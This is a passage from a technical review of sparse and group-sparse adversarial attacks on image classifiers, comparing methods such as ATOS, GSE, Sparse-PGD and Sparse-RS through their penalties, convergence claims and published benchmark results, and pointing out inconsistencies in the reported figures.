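where the sum covers the windows that contain $j$. Let $\sigma=0.1$ and consider a change of 0.02. If it is the only change in its windows, each exponential is 0.98. If other changes raise the energy of each window to 0.09, each exponential is 0.011, and the pull towards zero is 88 times weaker. Near the edge of a region, a pixel belongs to some windows with high energy and some with almost none, so the pull grows gradually with distance.

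The algorithm also multiplies $\lambda_s$ by $\sigma^2$ at each stage. This cancels the $1/\sigma^2$ in the gradient, so the pull on an isolated faint change does not grow as $\sigma$ shrinks. On CIFAR-10, with the settings for the hardest labels, $\lambda_s$ is 0.02, each pixel lies in 16 windows and the step length is 1, so a faint, isolated change loses about a third of its size at every step unless the classifier's loss restores it. In the late stages there is almost no pull on strong regions, so they keep their strength while faint changes elsewhere fade.

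A perturbation can have a low window count and still change many pixels. Suppose an attack changes the four corner pixels of a 16×16 square. Every 16×16 window that overlaps the square contains at least one of those corners, so changing the other 252 pixels adds no new windows. Once $\sigma$ is small, ATOS can therefore fill the square at almost no extra penalty if this lowers the loss. The penalty leads to compact regions because changes close together share windows, and the loss determines how many pixels inside those regions change.

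### The largest change and the final rounding

StrAttack sets the same upper limit on every change in every image. ATOS can instead penalise the largest change, so that the limit adapts to the image. The exact maximum has an awkward gradient, which acts on one value and jumps to another as soon as that one becomes larger. Heshmati and colleagues replace it with

$$\mathrm{sgn}(\delta_i)\,\frac{e^{p|\delta_i|}}{\sum_j e^{p|\delta_j|}},\qquad p=10^4 .$$

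The sizes of these entries add up to 1, and nearly all of the total goes to the largest changes. If the two largest are 0.1000 and 0.0999, they receive 73% and 27% of the pull. A change smaller by a full step of 1/255 receives essentially none. The term thus lowers the highest peaks together without weakening the rest of the perturbation. (In practice, the program first subtracts the largest change from every $|\delta_i|$, because numbers such as $e^{1000}$ are too large for it to represent.)

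In their tests of the pixel-wise version, Heshmati and colleagues use a preset limit as well as the adaptive penalty, capping every change during the search to make the comparison with other attacks fair.

A related penalty has since appeared in dense attacks. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, observe that attacks with a fixed cap push many values right up to it, which causes visible specks of colour. They penalise the largest change without smoothing it, by writing

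$$\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_{\lVert z\rVert_1\le\lambda}\langle\delta,z\rangle .$$

The best $z$ assigns its whole allowance to the largest change. The method alternates between updating $\delta$ and updating $z$, projecting onto the permitted set after each update. With a cap of 16 steps out of 255, the penalty improved two measures of image quality by 17% and 14% on average, while success rates stayed the same or rose. These attacks change pixels all over the image, so the result supports the penalty on peaks but doesn't show that it works in combination with windows.

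ATOS relies on a final rounding to real pixel values to produce exact zeros, and this can erase the changes to a whole window. If all 48 channel values in a 4×4 window change by 0.0019, just under half a pixel step, the changes have a combined norm of 0.013, but rounding removes them all.

Rounding can erase changes that the attack needs, so ATOS checks the label of the rounded image before any restart. A reported success therefore refers to an image that can be stored in a file. In the main group-wise tests, each restart doubles the weight on the loss. GSE's published algorithm has no rounding step, although its proximal step produces exact zeros during the first phase.

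### What the ATOS convergence theorem covers

Heshmati and colleagues prove that the sequence of perturbations converges to a critical point under two conditions. The objective must have the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which rules out functions so flat near a critical point that the search could drift forever. The sequence must also have at least one finite limit point, which clipping to the pixel range ensures by keeping every change between −1 and 1.

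The proof also requires that each step lower the objective by at least a fixed multiple of the step's squared length, and that the gradient be small after a short step. Heshmati and colleagues state that one can verify both properties as in earlier work, but they do not write out the verification for ATOS.

The theorem assumes one fixed objective, so it can apply to a single stage but not to the whole sequence of shrinking $\sigma$. In an untargeted attack, the objective can change even within a stage, because it depends on which wrong label is currently most probable. The theorem's objective also doesn't include the limits on pixel values, which the algorithm enforces by clipping after each step.

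The experiments also use longer steps than the theorem covers. Heshmati and colleagues bound how quickly the gradient of the smoothed count can change, and a safe step is at most the inverse of that bound. For 4×4 windows on CIFAR-10 and $\lambda_s=0.02$, this gives a step of about 0.03, even with the window penalty as the only term, but their experiments use a step of 1. The bound is conservative, so longer steps may well converge, but the theorem does not guarantee it. As with the homotopy attack, a critical point may also fail to fool the classifier.

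## How do attacks work when the number of blocks is capped?

GSE and ATOS adjust their weights until the label changes, so the number of blocks they change differs from image to image. With a cap, the attacker fixes a number $k$ in advance and tries to fool the classifier by changing at most $k$ blocks. Every model is then tested under the same limit and scored by its accuracy under attack, the share of all test images that it still labels correctly. Images that the model mislabels without any attack also lower this score. If accuracy falls from 93.9% to 1.7%, the attack success rate on images the model originally labelled correctly is 98.2%.

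The average size of the smallest successful perturbation can hide differences between models. Suppose an attacker needs 1, 1, 5 and 5 blocks to fool model A on four images, but 3 blocks on every image to fool model B. The average is 3 for both. With a budget of two blocks, A keeps 50% accuracy and B keeps 100%. With four blocks, A still keeps 50%, but B drops to zero.

A single cap therefore gives a ranking that may not hold at other budgets. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found many such changes among defences against dense attacks. When they varied the permitted Euclidean length on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. They recommend reporting accuracy at every budget, which for blocks is

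$$\rho(k)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[b_i>k],$$

where $b_i$ is the smallest number of blocks that fools the classifier on image $i$, or zero if the classifier already mislabels it. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation estimates the whole curve in one run. A capped attack needs a run for each budget, and *AttackBench* (2024) converts such attacks by searching for the smallest budget at which they succeed. Published block tests seldom go beyond four blocks, so a few runs would be enough.

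Neither kind of attack finds $b_i$ exactly. If an attack misses a successful perturbation, the model looks more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues warn that a high score can come from either a strong defence or a weak attack.

### How Sparse-PGD chooses what to change

Sparse-PGD adapts projected gradient descent, the standard dense attack with a budget, to a cap on pixels or blocks. Zhong and Liu use the split into magnitudes $p$ and a mask $m$ described earlier, and raise the loss on the true label. Each round updates the magnitudes with

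$$p\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(p+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_p\mathcal L)\big),$$

where the clipping keeps $x+p$ between 0 and 1. The attack also moves the continuous scores $s_g$ that rank the blocks, following their gradient scaled to a fixed length, and then switches on the top $k$.

Because small changes in the scores rarely alter this selection, their true gradient is almost always zero. Zhong and Liu therefore ignore the selection step when they compute the gradient. They use the slope of the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1:

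$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s_g}\approx\sigma'(s_g)\sum_{i\in g}p_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\delta_i}.$$

When a block is switched off, the sum estimates how much the loss would rise if the attacker applied the block's stored magnitudes. A promising block can therefore move up the ranking before any of its pixels change. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already used a similar mask to limit the number of changed values inside a few patches.

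Sparse-PGD has two ways of updating the stored magnitudes $p$. The "projected" version updates $p$ only in the selected blocks, so a block selected later enters with old values. The "unprojected" version updates $p$ everywhere. Because the update uses only the gradient's sign, the magnitude changes by the same amount at every pixel with a non-zero gradient, whatever its block's score. This keeps the values in unselected blocks current, but they are based on the image before those blocks enter and may not suit the image that results. Zhong and Liu find that each version succeeds on some images where the other fails, so they run both.

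If the selection stays the same for several rounds and the attack still hasn't succeeded, Sparse-PGD replaces all the scores with random ones. In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels, an older sparse attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained against $\ell_1$-bounded attacks to 49.4%. Splitting the perturbation into magnitudes and a mask weakened the attack, and accuracy rose to 58.0%. Adding continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding random resets lowered it further to 18.1%.

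Attacks on blocks need smaller steps and a longer wait before a reset than attacks on single pixels. Zhong and Liu reduce the step $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.0125 and wait 50 rounds instead of three. When they used one 5×5 patch to attack a model trained with Sparse-PGD, its accuracy was 58.1% with the large step and 26.7% with the small one, so a tester who reused the pixel settings would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

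### From a map of positions to a mask

For patches, the scores belong to positions. A 32×32 image has 28×28 = 784 possible positions for a 5×5 patch, and the attack switches on the best $k$ of them in a map $v$ of zeros and ones. It then expands the map into a pixel mask:

$$m=\min\big(\mathrm{TConv}(v,K),\,1\big).$$

The transposed convolution $\mathrm{TConv}$ places a copy of the shape $K$ at every position marked 1 and adds the copies. For example, if two 2×2 squares overlap at one pixel, the sum there is 2, and the minimum reduces it to 1. The resulting mask covers seven pixels.

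The shape $K$ can be any small pattern of zeros and ones, such as a square, a star or a letter. Full rows and columns work the same way, and a 1×1 shape gives the ordinary pixel-sparse attack. To update the scores, the attack runs an ordinary convolution with $K$, which sums the gradient over all the pixels that a block at each position would cover.

An attack can switch on more windows than it needs to cover the perturbation. For example, three neighbouring 3×3 windows, each one pixel further right than the last, fill a strip three pixels high and five wide, but the first and third windows alone cover that strip. The attack has then used a budget of three windows on a perturbation that needs only two, which can make a model look slightly more robust than it is.

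In the 3×3 check described earlier, Zhong and Liu found little overcounting for budgets below five, but more as the budget grew. Their accuracy tests use only one or two patches. Overcounting cannot occur at those budgets if every pixel in the selected patches changes, because no single window can cover two different patches. Two overlapping patches still change fewer pixels than two separate ones.

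### Searching without gradients

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that needs only a model's class scores. Its patch version starts with a patch of randomly placed squares, each with every colour channel set to its minimum or maximum. In an untargeted attack, four of every five proposals repaint a random square inside the patch, and the fifth moves the whole patch. The attack queries the model on each proposal and keeps the change only if it reduces the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

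The proposals become smaller as the search goes on. The repainted squares first cover 40% of the patch, then shrink to single pixels and finally to single colour channels. A move can initially shift the patch by up to three quarters of the image's width, but this limit falls steadily to zero.

Croce and colleagues tested the attack on 500 ImageNet images with two ordinarily trained classifiers, VGG and ResNet. For untargeted attacks, they allowed 10,000 queries per image and a 20×20 patch, which covers 0.8% of a 224×224 image. The attack succeeded on 87.8% of images for VGG and 79.5% for ResNet. Half the images needed fewer than about 440 queries, but the means were 2,160 for VGG and 2,808 for ResNet because failed attempts use all 10,000. TPA, an earlier black-box patch attack, succeeded on 46.1% of images for VGG and 49.0% for ResNet.

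Targeted attacks were harder. Even with a 40×40 patch and 50,000 queries, Sparse-RS caused the model to predict a randomly chosen target label on only 72.7% of images for VGG and 55.6% for ResNet. LOAP, a white-box attack that also optimises the patch's position and content, succeeded on 99.4% and 94.8%. LOAP's lead in the untargeted test on ResNet was only 2.7 percentage points, so Sparse-RS's lack of gradient access mattered much more in targeted attacks.

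### Accuracy at fixed budgets

Zhong and Liu later extended Sparse-RS to rows and other shapes and compared it with Sparse-PGD. The table gives the accuracy of their ordinarily trained models under attack. Before the attack, the CIFAR-10 model, a version of ResNet-18, has 93.9% accuracy, and the ImageNet-100 model, a ResNet-34, has 83.0%. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Test images | Budget | Share of pixels | Sparse-RS | LOAP | Sparse-PGD (projected) |
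|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two 3×3 patches | 1.8% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | One 5×5 patch | 2.4% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | One row | 3.1% | 22.5% | – | 1.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | Two 10×10 patches | 0.4% | 13.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | One row | 0.4% | 54.8% | – | 5.2% |

Sparse-PGD's lead over LOAP is small on these models and disappears for the two larger patches. Its lead over Sparse-RS is much greater, especially for rows, but each Sparse-PGD iteration uses a gradient and takes about three times as much computation as a Sparse-RS query. The table leaves out a published test with one 14×14 patch on ImageNet-100 because most of that test's figures for the ordinary model repeat those for the 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10. One of the repeated figures, 1.7%, is impossible with 500 test images.

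Fu and colleagues provide a longer curve, using 2,500 images from the full ImageNet. They attacked ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a classifier that cuts the image into patches and processes each as a unit. The attacker could change up to four of the 196 patches in a fixed grid, each 16×16 pixels.

| Classifier | Largest permitted change | One patch | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
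| ResNet-50 | No limit | 24.0% | 6.7% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 8 steps out of 255 | 51.2% | 36.7% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| DeiT-S | No limit | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For ResNet-50, Fu and colleagues selected the patches with the largest average gradients and then optimised only their content. With one patch, this reduced accuracy to 24.0%, compared with 31.6% for a patch chosen at random. With four patches, random selection was slightly more effective, leaving accuracy at 0.6% rather than 1.0%. The choice of location therefore matters most when very few patches are allowed. The 24.0% figure is an upper limit on ResNet-50's accuracy against the best possible single patch, because an attack that could revise its choice of location might reduce accuracy further.

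Most of these budgets allow changes of any strength. Limiting the strength as well makes the test closer to StrAttack, which was designed to make faint changes in a few regions, but the attacker then has to change a larger area. On the ordinary ImageNet-100 model, Zhong and Liu's strongest combination of attacks on a 208-pixel circle reduced accuracy to 8.8% with changes of up to 64 steps out of 255, but only to 44.2% with changes of up to 8 steps. When the region was a letter A of 1,747 pixels, accuracy fell to 2.0% even at 8 steps.

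### Why combine a gradient attack with a black-box one?

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 iterations each. Once an attack fools the model on an image, the later attacks skip that image.

Zhong and Liu add the black-box attack, Sparse-RS, because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients give little or misleading information about how to fool it. A gradient attack then fails even if a successful perturbation exists. Masking affects some models much more than others. With 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS reduced the accuracy of one model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks to 6.1%, while the better version of Sparse-PGD reduced it to 9.0%. For a model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, Sparse-RS left 10.5% accuracy and Sparse-PGD left 5.8%. Combining the two attacks left the models with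 5.3% and 4.9%, respectively. The gap between the attacks was widest on a model trained with Sparse-PGD itself, which kept 36.2% accuracy under Sparse-RS and 75.3% under Sparse-PGD.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* traces the problem to how each attack accepts changes. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but sparse attacks often change a pixel completely. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, even those that make the image less adversarial, while Sparse-RS keeps only improvements.

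Keeping only the changes that help can greatly reduce the number of steps an attack needs. Suppose, as a simple model, that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs at least ten of them to be useful. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every step, it succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. If it swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only swaps that help, it needs about 300 steps on average.

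The evidence for the combination is weaker for patches than for single pixels. On the ordinary models, projected Sparse-PGD alone reduced accuracy to 1.9% with two 3×3 patches and 4.6% with two 10×10 patches, while the combination reduced it to 1.7% and 4.0%. Even on models trained with sparse attacks, the combination lowered accuracy in the patch tests by at most 1.6 percentage points more. One likely reason is that a 5×5 colour patch has 75 values to set, and gradients are better for setting values than for choosing pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* finds that the gradient's sign is a more reliable guide to a pixel's new value than the gradient's size is to which pixel to change.

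Running all three attacks is also slow. On another model trained with Sparse-PGD, where the earlier attacks fail on many images and the last one must try them too, the combined pixel test took 148 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor. The merged search in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the gradient to propose changes and the loss to decide which to accept. In 17 of 18 main tests, it beat the combination or came within one percentage point of it. On CIFAR-10, it ran 3.7 to 5 times faster than the three attacks run in full. With 50 changed pixels, it reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 to 3.3%, compared with 27.3% when it accepted every proposal. All of these tests capped the number of pixels, so they don't show how well the merged search would work with blocks.

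## What does confining a perturbation cost in success rate and in changed pixels?

Confining a perturbation limits the attacker's options, so with a perfect search it could never reduce the number of pixels needed to fool a classifier or raise the success rate at a given strength. Only experiments can show how large the loss is in practice. Running the same attack with and without grouping is more informative than comparing two different attacks, which also differ in their search methods and settings. The papers on ATOS and FWnucl both include such tests.

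### The same attack with and without grouping

Heshmati and colleagues tested a pixel-wise version of ATOS, which treats each pixel as its own group, and a group-wise version with overlapping windows. They attacked every CIFAR-10 test image that a small convolutional network (CNN) classified correctly. They also attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images on each of two larger models, ResNet152 and the vision transformer ViT-s16. The "faint" columns show versions that also penalise the largest change. All versions succeeded on every image, and the table gives the average number of changed pixels.

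| Classifier | Goal | Pixel-wise | Group-wise | Ratio | Pixel-wise, faint | Group-wise, faint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Untargeted | 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 48 | 101 | 2.1 |
| CNN | Hardest label | 16 | 52 | 3.3 | 114 | 172 | 1.5 |
| ResNet152 | Untargeted | 98 | 666 | 6.8 | 739 | 1,342 | 1.8 |
| ResNet152 | Hardest label | 396 | 1,957 | 4.9 | 1,896 | 3,455 | 1.8 |
| ViT-s16 | Untargeted | 211 | 860 | 4.1 | 459 | 1,249 | 2.7 |
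| ViT-s16 | Hardest label | 501 | 2,644 | 5.3 | 1,373 | 3,829 | 2.8 |

Grouping multiplied the number of changed pixels by 2.5 to 6.8 when changes could have any strength, but only by 1.5 to 2.8 when the attack also kept them faint. This is probably because faint changes need many pixels even without grouping. On ResNet152, the pixel-wise attack went from 98 pixels to 739 when it had to limit its largest change. The lower ratios slightly understate the effect of grouping, because the group-wise perturbations had larger maximum changes. For the hardest labels on the transformer, these averaged 0.066, compared with 0.040 for the pixel-wise attack.

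Some of the extra pixels may come from ATOS itself, because its window penalty barely rises when the attack fills in a region it has already entered. The 666 pixels on ResNet152 therefore probably include some that the attack could have left unchanged. However, pixel-wise ATOS is not always the sparsest alternative. GSA-SCAD, which starts with a dense perturbation and gradually removes values from it, changed only 142 pixels on the transformer, with a success rate of 99.9%.

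Grouping changes more pixels but makes the perturbation more concentrated. Heshmati and colleagues do not report window counts for the pixel-wise version, but a pixel belongs to at most 64 windows of 8×8 pixels. The 98 pixels changed on ResNet152 therefore touched at most 6,272 windows on average, compared with 998 for the group-wise version. Grouping reduced the window count by a factor of at most 6.3 and increased the number of pixels by a factor of 6.8. On CIFAR-10, the window count fell by a factor of at most 2.6.

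Confining a perturbation lowers the success rate only when the perturbation's size is fixed. One version of FWnucl limits the nuclear norm of the perturbation over the whole image, while the group version limits the sum of the nuclear norms of its blocks. By the triangle inequality, this sum is never smaller than the whole-image norm. At the same radius, the group version therefore allows only some of the perturbations that the whole-image version allows.

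Kazemi and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used a ResNet-18 that was trained to resist dense attacks and had 90% accuracy before the attack.

| Version | Radius | Accuracy under attack | Changed pixels (of 1,024) | Euclidean length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1 | 32.6% | 1,022 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| Group | 1 | 74.5% | 148 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Group | 3 | 34.6% | 225 | 2.02 | 0.42 |
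| Group | 5 | 17.6% | 297 | 2.70 | 0.49 |

At radius 1, the group-sparse attack changed 86% fewer pixels than the whole-image attack, but the classifier still classified more than twice as many images correctly. Raising the radius to 3 recovered nearly all of the lost success. The perturbation was then 23% longer than the whole-image one and its largest change was almost twice as big, but it still changed fewer than a quarter of the pixels.

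Kazemi and colleagues emphasise a more favourable result on MNIST, where grouping cut the changed pixels to about an eighth and lowered the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points. But both versions rarely succeeded in that test. The whole-image version reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 96.3% and the group version reduced it to 97.0%, so grouping lost about a fifth of the successes.

### Group-sparse attacks compared with one another

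Sadiku and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with five ordinarily trained classifiers and 10,000 images for each untargeted test. ResNet20 and WideResNet classify CIFAR-10 images, and the other three classify ImageNet photographs. Each cell below gives the average number of changed pixels, then the average number of overlapping windows touched, then the attack success rate if it was below 100%.

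| Classifier, untargeted | GSE | StrAttack | FWnucl |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 42 / 177 | 118 / 428 | 460 / 594 (94.6%) |
| WideResNet | 73 / 229 | 79 / 289 | 303 / 438 (97.6%) |
| ResNet50 | 1,629 / 3,428 | 7,265 / 11,693 | 13,760 / 16,345 (47.4%) |
| VGG19 | 814 / 1,855 | 3,035 / 6,130 | 5,964 / 7,431 (85.8%) |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 941 / 1,964 | 3,589 / 8,152 | 7,515 / 9,152 (57.9%) |

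GSE had the lowest counts on every classifier, but its lead over StrAttack depended heavily on the model. It changed 78% fewer pixels on ResNet50 and only 7% fewer on WideResNet. (Sadiku and colleagues describe GSE's perturbations on ResNet50 as covering 0.5% of the image, but 1,629 pixels are 1.8% of a 299×299 image.)

The targeted tests used 1,000 images per classifier. On CIFAR-10, Sadiku and colleagues tried all nine wrong labels, and on ImageNet they tried ten random ones. The averages over all labels were:

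| Classifier, targeted | GSE | StrAttack | FWnucl |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 86 / 262 | 231 / 534 | 373 / 564 (85.8%) |
| WideResNet | 112 / 238 (94.8%) | 196 / 431 (98.8%) | 269 / 390 (82.1%) |
| ResNet50 | 12,014 / 16,724 | 15,071 / 20,921 | 19,356 / 26,591 (7.3%) |
| VGG19 | 6,580 / 10,204 | 11,568 / 17,564 | 9,134 / 12,050 (18.3%) |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 2,667 / 4,571 | 8,729 / 13,349 | 6,002 / 7,427 (11.2%) |

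When GSE had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, it changed 13% of the image's pixels on ResNet50, seven times as many as in the untargeted test. For the hardest of the ten labels, it changed 21,675 pixels, about a quarter of the image, which is a lot for a sparse attack. On WideResNet, GSE also succeeded less often than StrAttack, reaching the hardest label for 85.2% of images compared with 93.1% for StrAttack.

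The abstract of the GSE paper reports gains in group-wise sparsity of 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet for average targeted attacks. The CIFAR-10 figure is the reduction in windows relative to StrAttack on ResNet20. The ImageNet figure is the reduction relative to FWnucl on the transformer, where FWnucl's average of 7,427 windows covers only the 11.2% of attempts that succeeded. Compared with StrAttack, which always succeeded, GSE touched 66% fewer windows on the transformer and 20% fewer on ResNet50. The paper's 70.2% gain for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 is also relative to FWnucl, and falls to 59% against StrAttack.

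The homotopy attack and SAPF appear in a smaller test because the homotopy attack was too slow to run on more than 100 images. All three attacks below succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

| Attack on ResNet20 | Changed pixels | Windows touched | Euclidean length | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE, untargeted | 42.5 | 180 | 0.76 | 2.93 |
| Homotopy, untargeted | 55.3 | 256 | 0.64 | 499 |
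| SAPF, untargeted | 87.3 | 324 | 0.41 | 250 |
| GSE, targeted | 107 | 301 | 1.13 | 4.08 |
| Homotopy, targeted | 113 | 394 | 1.05 | 754 |
| SAPF, targeted | 109 | 346 | 0.78 | 277 |

In the untargeted rows, GSE's perturbations were more concentrated than SAPF's, touching 44% fewer windows, but they were also 85% longer. Sadiku and colleagues regard length as secondary for group-sparse attacks, which is reasonable when the aim is to locate vulnerable regions but less so when it is to stay invisible.

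In the targeted setting, all three attacks change almost the same number of pixels, so GSE's advantage there is where it places the changes. SAPF may also be at a disadvantage because it fixes the number of changed values in advance. Sadiku and colleagues set that number as low as they could while keeping success at 100%. If they used the same number for every image, it had to be high enough for the hardest one, so SAPF changed more values than necessary on the easy ones.

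### Fewer pixels or fewer windows?

A perturbation can touch fewer windows without changing fewer pixels. In the test of GSE's first phase described earlier, the extra region-growing rounds also reduced the number of windows touched from 3,529 to 2,656, but the number of changed pixels showed no clear trend.

A comparison of GSE and ATOS suggests that perturbing fewer windows can require changing more pixels. Heshmati and colleagues reran GSE and FWnucl on the classifiers they had used for ATOS and counted the 8×8 windows each attack perturbed. The cells have the same format as before.

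| Classifier | Goal | GSE | ATOS | FWnucl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Untargeted | 29 / 150 (98.6%) | 15 / 146 | 139 / 404 (78.9%) |
| CNN | Hardest label | 75 / 267 (98.7%) | 52 / 259 | 182 / 462 (14.4%) |
| ResNet152 | Untargeted | 558 / 1,392 (98.4%) | 666 / 998 | 17,663 / 19,647 (65.5%) |
| ResNet152 | Hardest label | 2,953 / 5,830 (99.6%) | 1,957 / 2,261 | 15,944 / 19,215 (45.3%) |
| ViT-s16 | Untargeted | 374 / 1,107 | 860 / 860 | 16,734 / 18,956 (86.1%) |
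| ViT-s16 | Hardest label | 2,325 / 5,113 (99.7%) | 2,644 / 2,644 | 16,197 / 17,586 (22.5%) |

In the untargeted test on ResNet152, ATOS changed 19% more pixels than GSE but touched 28% fewer windows, so which attack is sparser depends on whether one counts pixels or windows. On the CIFAR-10 network, ATOS halved the number of changed pixels but reduced the window count by only 3%. Fifteen pixels packed into a square away from the image's edges would touch about 118 windows, so for perturbations this small, the window count depends mostly on the window's width, and changing fewer pixels barely lowers it.

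The faint version of ATOS had a clearer lead over StrAttack. In the untargeted test on the transformer, it changed 1,249 pixels and touched 1,715 windows, compared with 6,111 and 9,581 for StrAttack. Its largest change was also smaller, at 0.029 against 0.042.

### Success rates and averages

GSE and ATOS adjust their weights until the label changes, so a reader can learn little about either attack from a success rate of 100%. Sadiku and colleagues also chose GSE's other settings by a grid search that kept only settings with 100% success.

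FWnucl looks unreliable in these tables partly because Sadiku and colleagues ran it with a fixed radius of 5, whereas GSE and StrAttack have no fixed limit on the total size of the perturbation. In Kazemi and colleagues' own tests on 4,000 ImageNet images, the whole-image version of FWnucl with the same radius reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 0.17%. They measured the group version's success only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The group version has fewer perturbations to choose from at any given radius, so the 47.4% in the rerun does not contradict the original result.

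The tester's choice of settings can matter even more. In Sadiku and colleagues' test on ResNet50, FWnucl never succeeded for the hardest of ten random labels. Heshmati and colleagues targeted the label to which ResNet152 gave the lowest probability, normally a harder task, and FWnucl succeeded for 45.3% of images. The networks differ, but Heshmati and colleagues also relaxed each attack's settings for images on which it had failed.

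The averages leave out failed attempts, which makes FWnucl look better than it is on ResNet152. It changed an average of 17,663 pixels in the untargeted test and 15,944 for the hardest label, although a harder goal can't require a smaller perturbation on the same image. The average fell because the hardest-label figure covers only the 45.3% of images on which the attack succeeded. The homotopy attack's average on the CIFAR-10 network is just as misleading. For the hardest labels, it changed 160 pixels, compared with 172 for the faint ATOS version, but it succeeded on only 51% of images, while ATOS succeeded on all of them.

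Even a few failures can affect a close ranking. GSE failed on 16 of the 1,000 images in the untargeted test on ResNet152. If those images had needed more than about 7,300 changed pixels each, including them would have raised GSE's average above ATOS's 666. That many is plausible, since StrAttack, under its limit on strength, needed an average of 9,324 pixels in the same test. The accuracy curves that Scionis and colleagues recommend would avoid the problem, but neither paper includes one.

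### Who tuned the baselines?

Every comparison in this section comes from people testing their own attack against earlier ones. Sadiku and colleagues tuned GSE to minimise the sum of changed pixels and clusters, two of the measures they then used to rank the attacks. They ran StrAttack with its published settings, which Xu and colleagues had chosen for other networks. They also gave every attack 200 iterations, but an iteration involves different work in each attack. In the untargeted test, SAPF took 85 times as long as GSE for the same nominal number of iterations.

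Heshmati and colleagues searched for good settings for the older attacks as well as for ATOS, and GSE changed fewer pixels than in its own paper. On ResNet152, it changed 558 pixels in the untargeted test and 2,953 for the hardest label, compared with the 1,629 and 21,675 originally published for ResNet50. Better tuning is only one possible reason, because the models and the choice of labels also changed. In the direct comparison, GSE changed fewer pixels than ATOS, which changed 666. Comparing that 666 with GSE's published 1,629 would wrongly suggest that ATOS changes less than half as many pixels as GSE.

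A failed rerun of an attack can distort a ranking far more. When Kazemi and colleagues ran StrAttack on CIFAR-10, it changed 1,011 of the 1,024 pixels but left ResNet-18 with 57.8% accuracy. They also report an average largest change of 2.05, which is impossible if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so they must have used another scale or made an error. In the other two papers, StrAttack fooled ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers on every image and changed only 118 and 170 pixels in untargeted attacks. Resistance to dense attacks makes a classifier harder to fool, but it hardly explains why an attack designed to leave blocks untouched would change almost the whole image. The result is therefore weak evidence that FWnucl is sparser than StrAttack.

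Window counts are also hard to compare between papers, and Sadiku and colleagues do not state their window size. For the easiest target labels on CIFAR-10, GSE changed 29.6 pixels in 1.06 clusters and touched 137 windows, which suggests windows 7 or 8 pixels wide. Even with the same window size, the ImageNet counts would differ if the two teams used different image sizes.

### Pixel and window counts that should not match

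In four entries of Heshmati and colleagues' tables, the number of changed pixels equals the number of windows touched. Three are for ATOS (860 and 2,644 on the transformer, and 3,455 for the faint version on ResNet152), and the fourth is for StrAttack (9,324 on ResNet152).

Away from the image's edges, these counts cannot be equal. For $n$ changed pixels, the number of 8×8 windows touched is lowest when the pixels form a square. The square is $\sqrt n$ pixels wide, and a window touches it from $\sqrt n+7$ positions in each direction, so the number of windows is at least

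$$(\sqrt n+7)^2=n+14\sqrt n+49 .$$

For 860 pixels, this gives about 1,320 windows. Every image has at least 63 more windows than pixels, so the averages must also differ by at least 63.

There are exceptions because windows cannot extend beyond the image border. A square of changed pixels in the corner of an image touches exactly as many windows as it has pixels, and a perturbation that covers most of the image can touch fewer. Neither case is likely to describe the average of 1,000 photographs in which ATOS changed only a few per cent of the pixels. A copying error between two neighbouring columns is a simpler explanation.

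The comparison between ATOS and GSE in the untargeted test on the transformer depends on which of the two numbers is wrong. If ATOS touched 860 windows, it was more concentrated than GSE, which touched 1,107, and the grouping ratio of 4.1 in the first table is too high. If 860 is the number of pixels, ATOS touched more than 860 windows, and GSE may have done better on both measures.

The formula also casts some doubt on the ResNet152 result that shows the trade-off between pixels and windows. A square of 666 pixels would touch about 1,076 windows, but the reported average is 998. An average can fall below the formula's value when a few images need very large perturbations and most need small ones, because the minimum number of windows rises more slowly as regions grow. Even so, nearly all of the perturbations would have to be single compact regions or lie against an edge. The gap is wider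 for the hardest labels, with 2,261 windows reported and about 2,625 for a single square. ATOS may well produce more concentrated perturbations than GSE on this network, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Running times

Sadiku and colleagues measured running times on one graphics processor, attacking 100 images at a time. The table gives seconds per image for untargeted attacks.

| Classifier | GSE | StrAttack | FWnucl |
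|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 3.18 | 15.2 | 9.93 |
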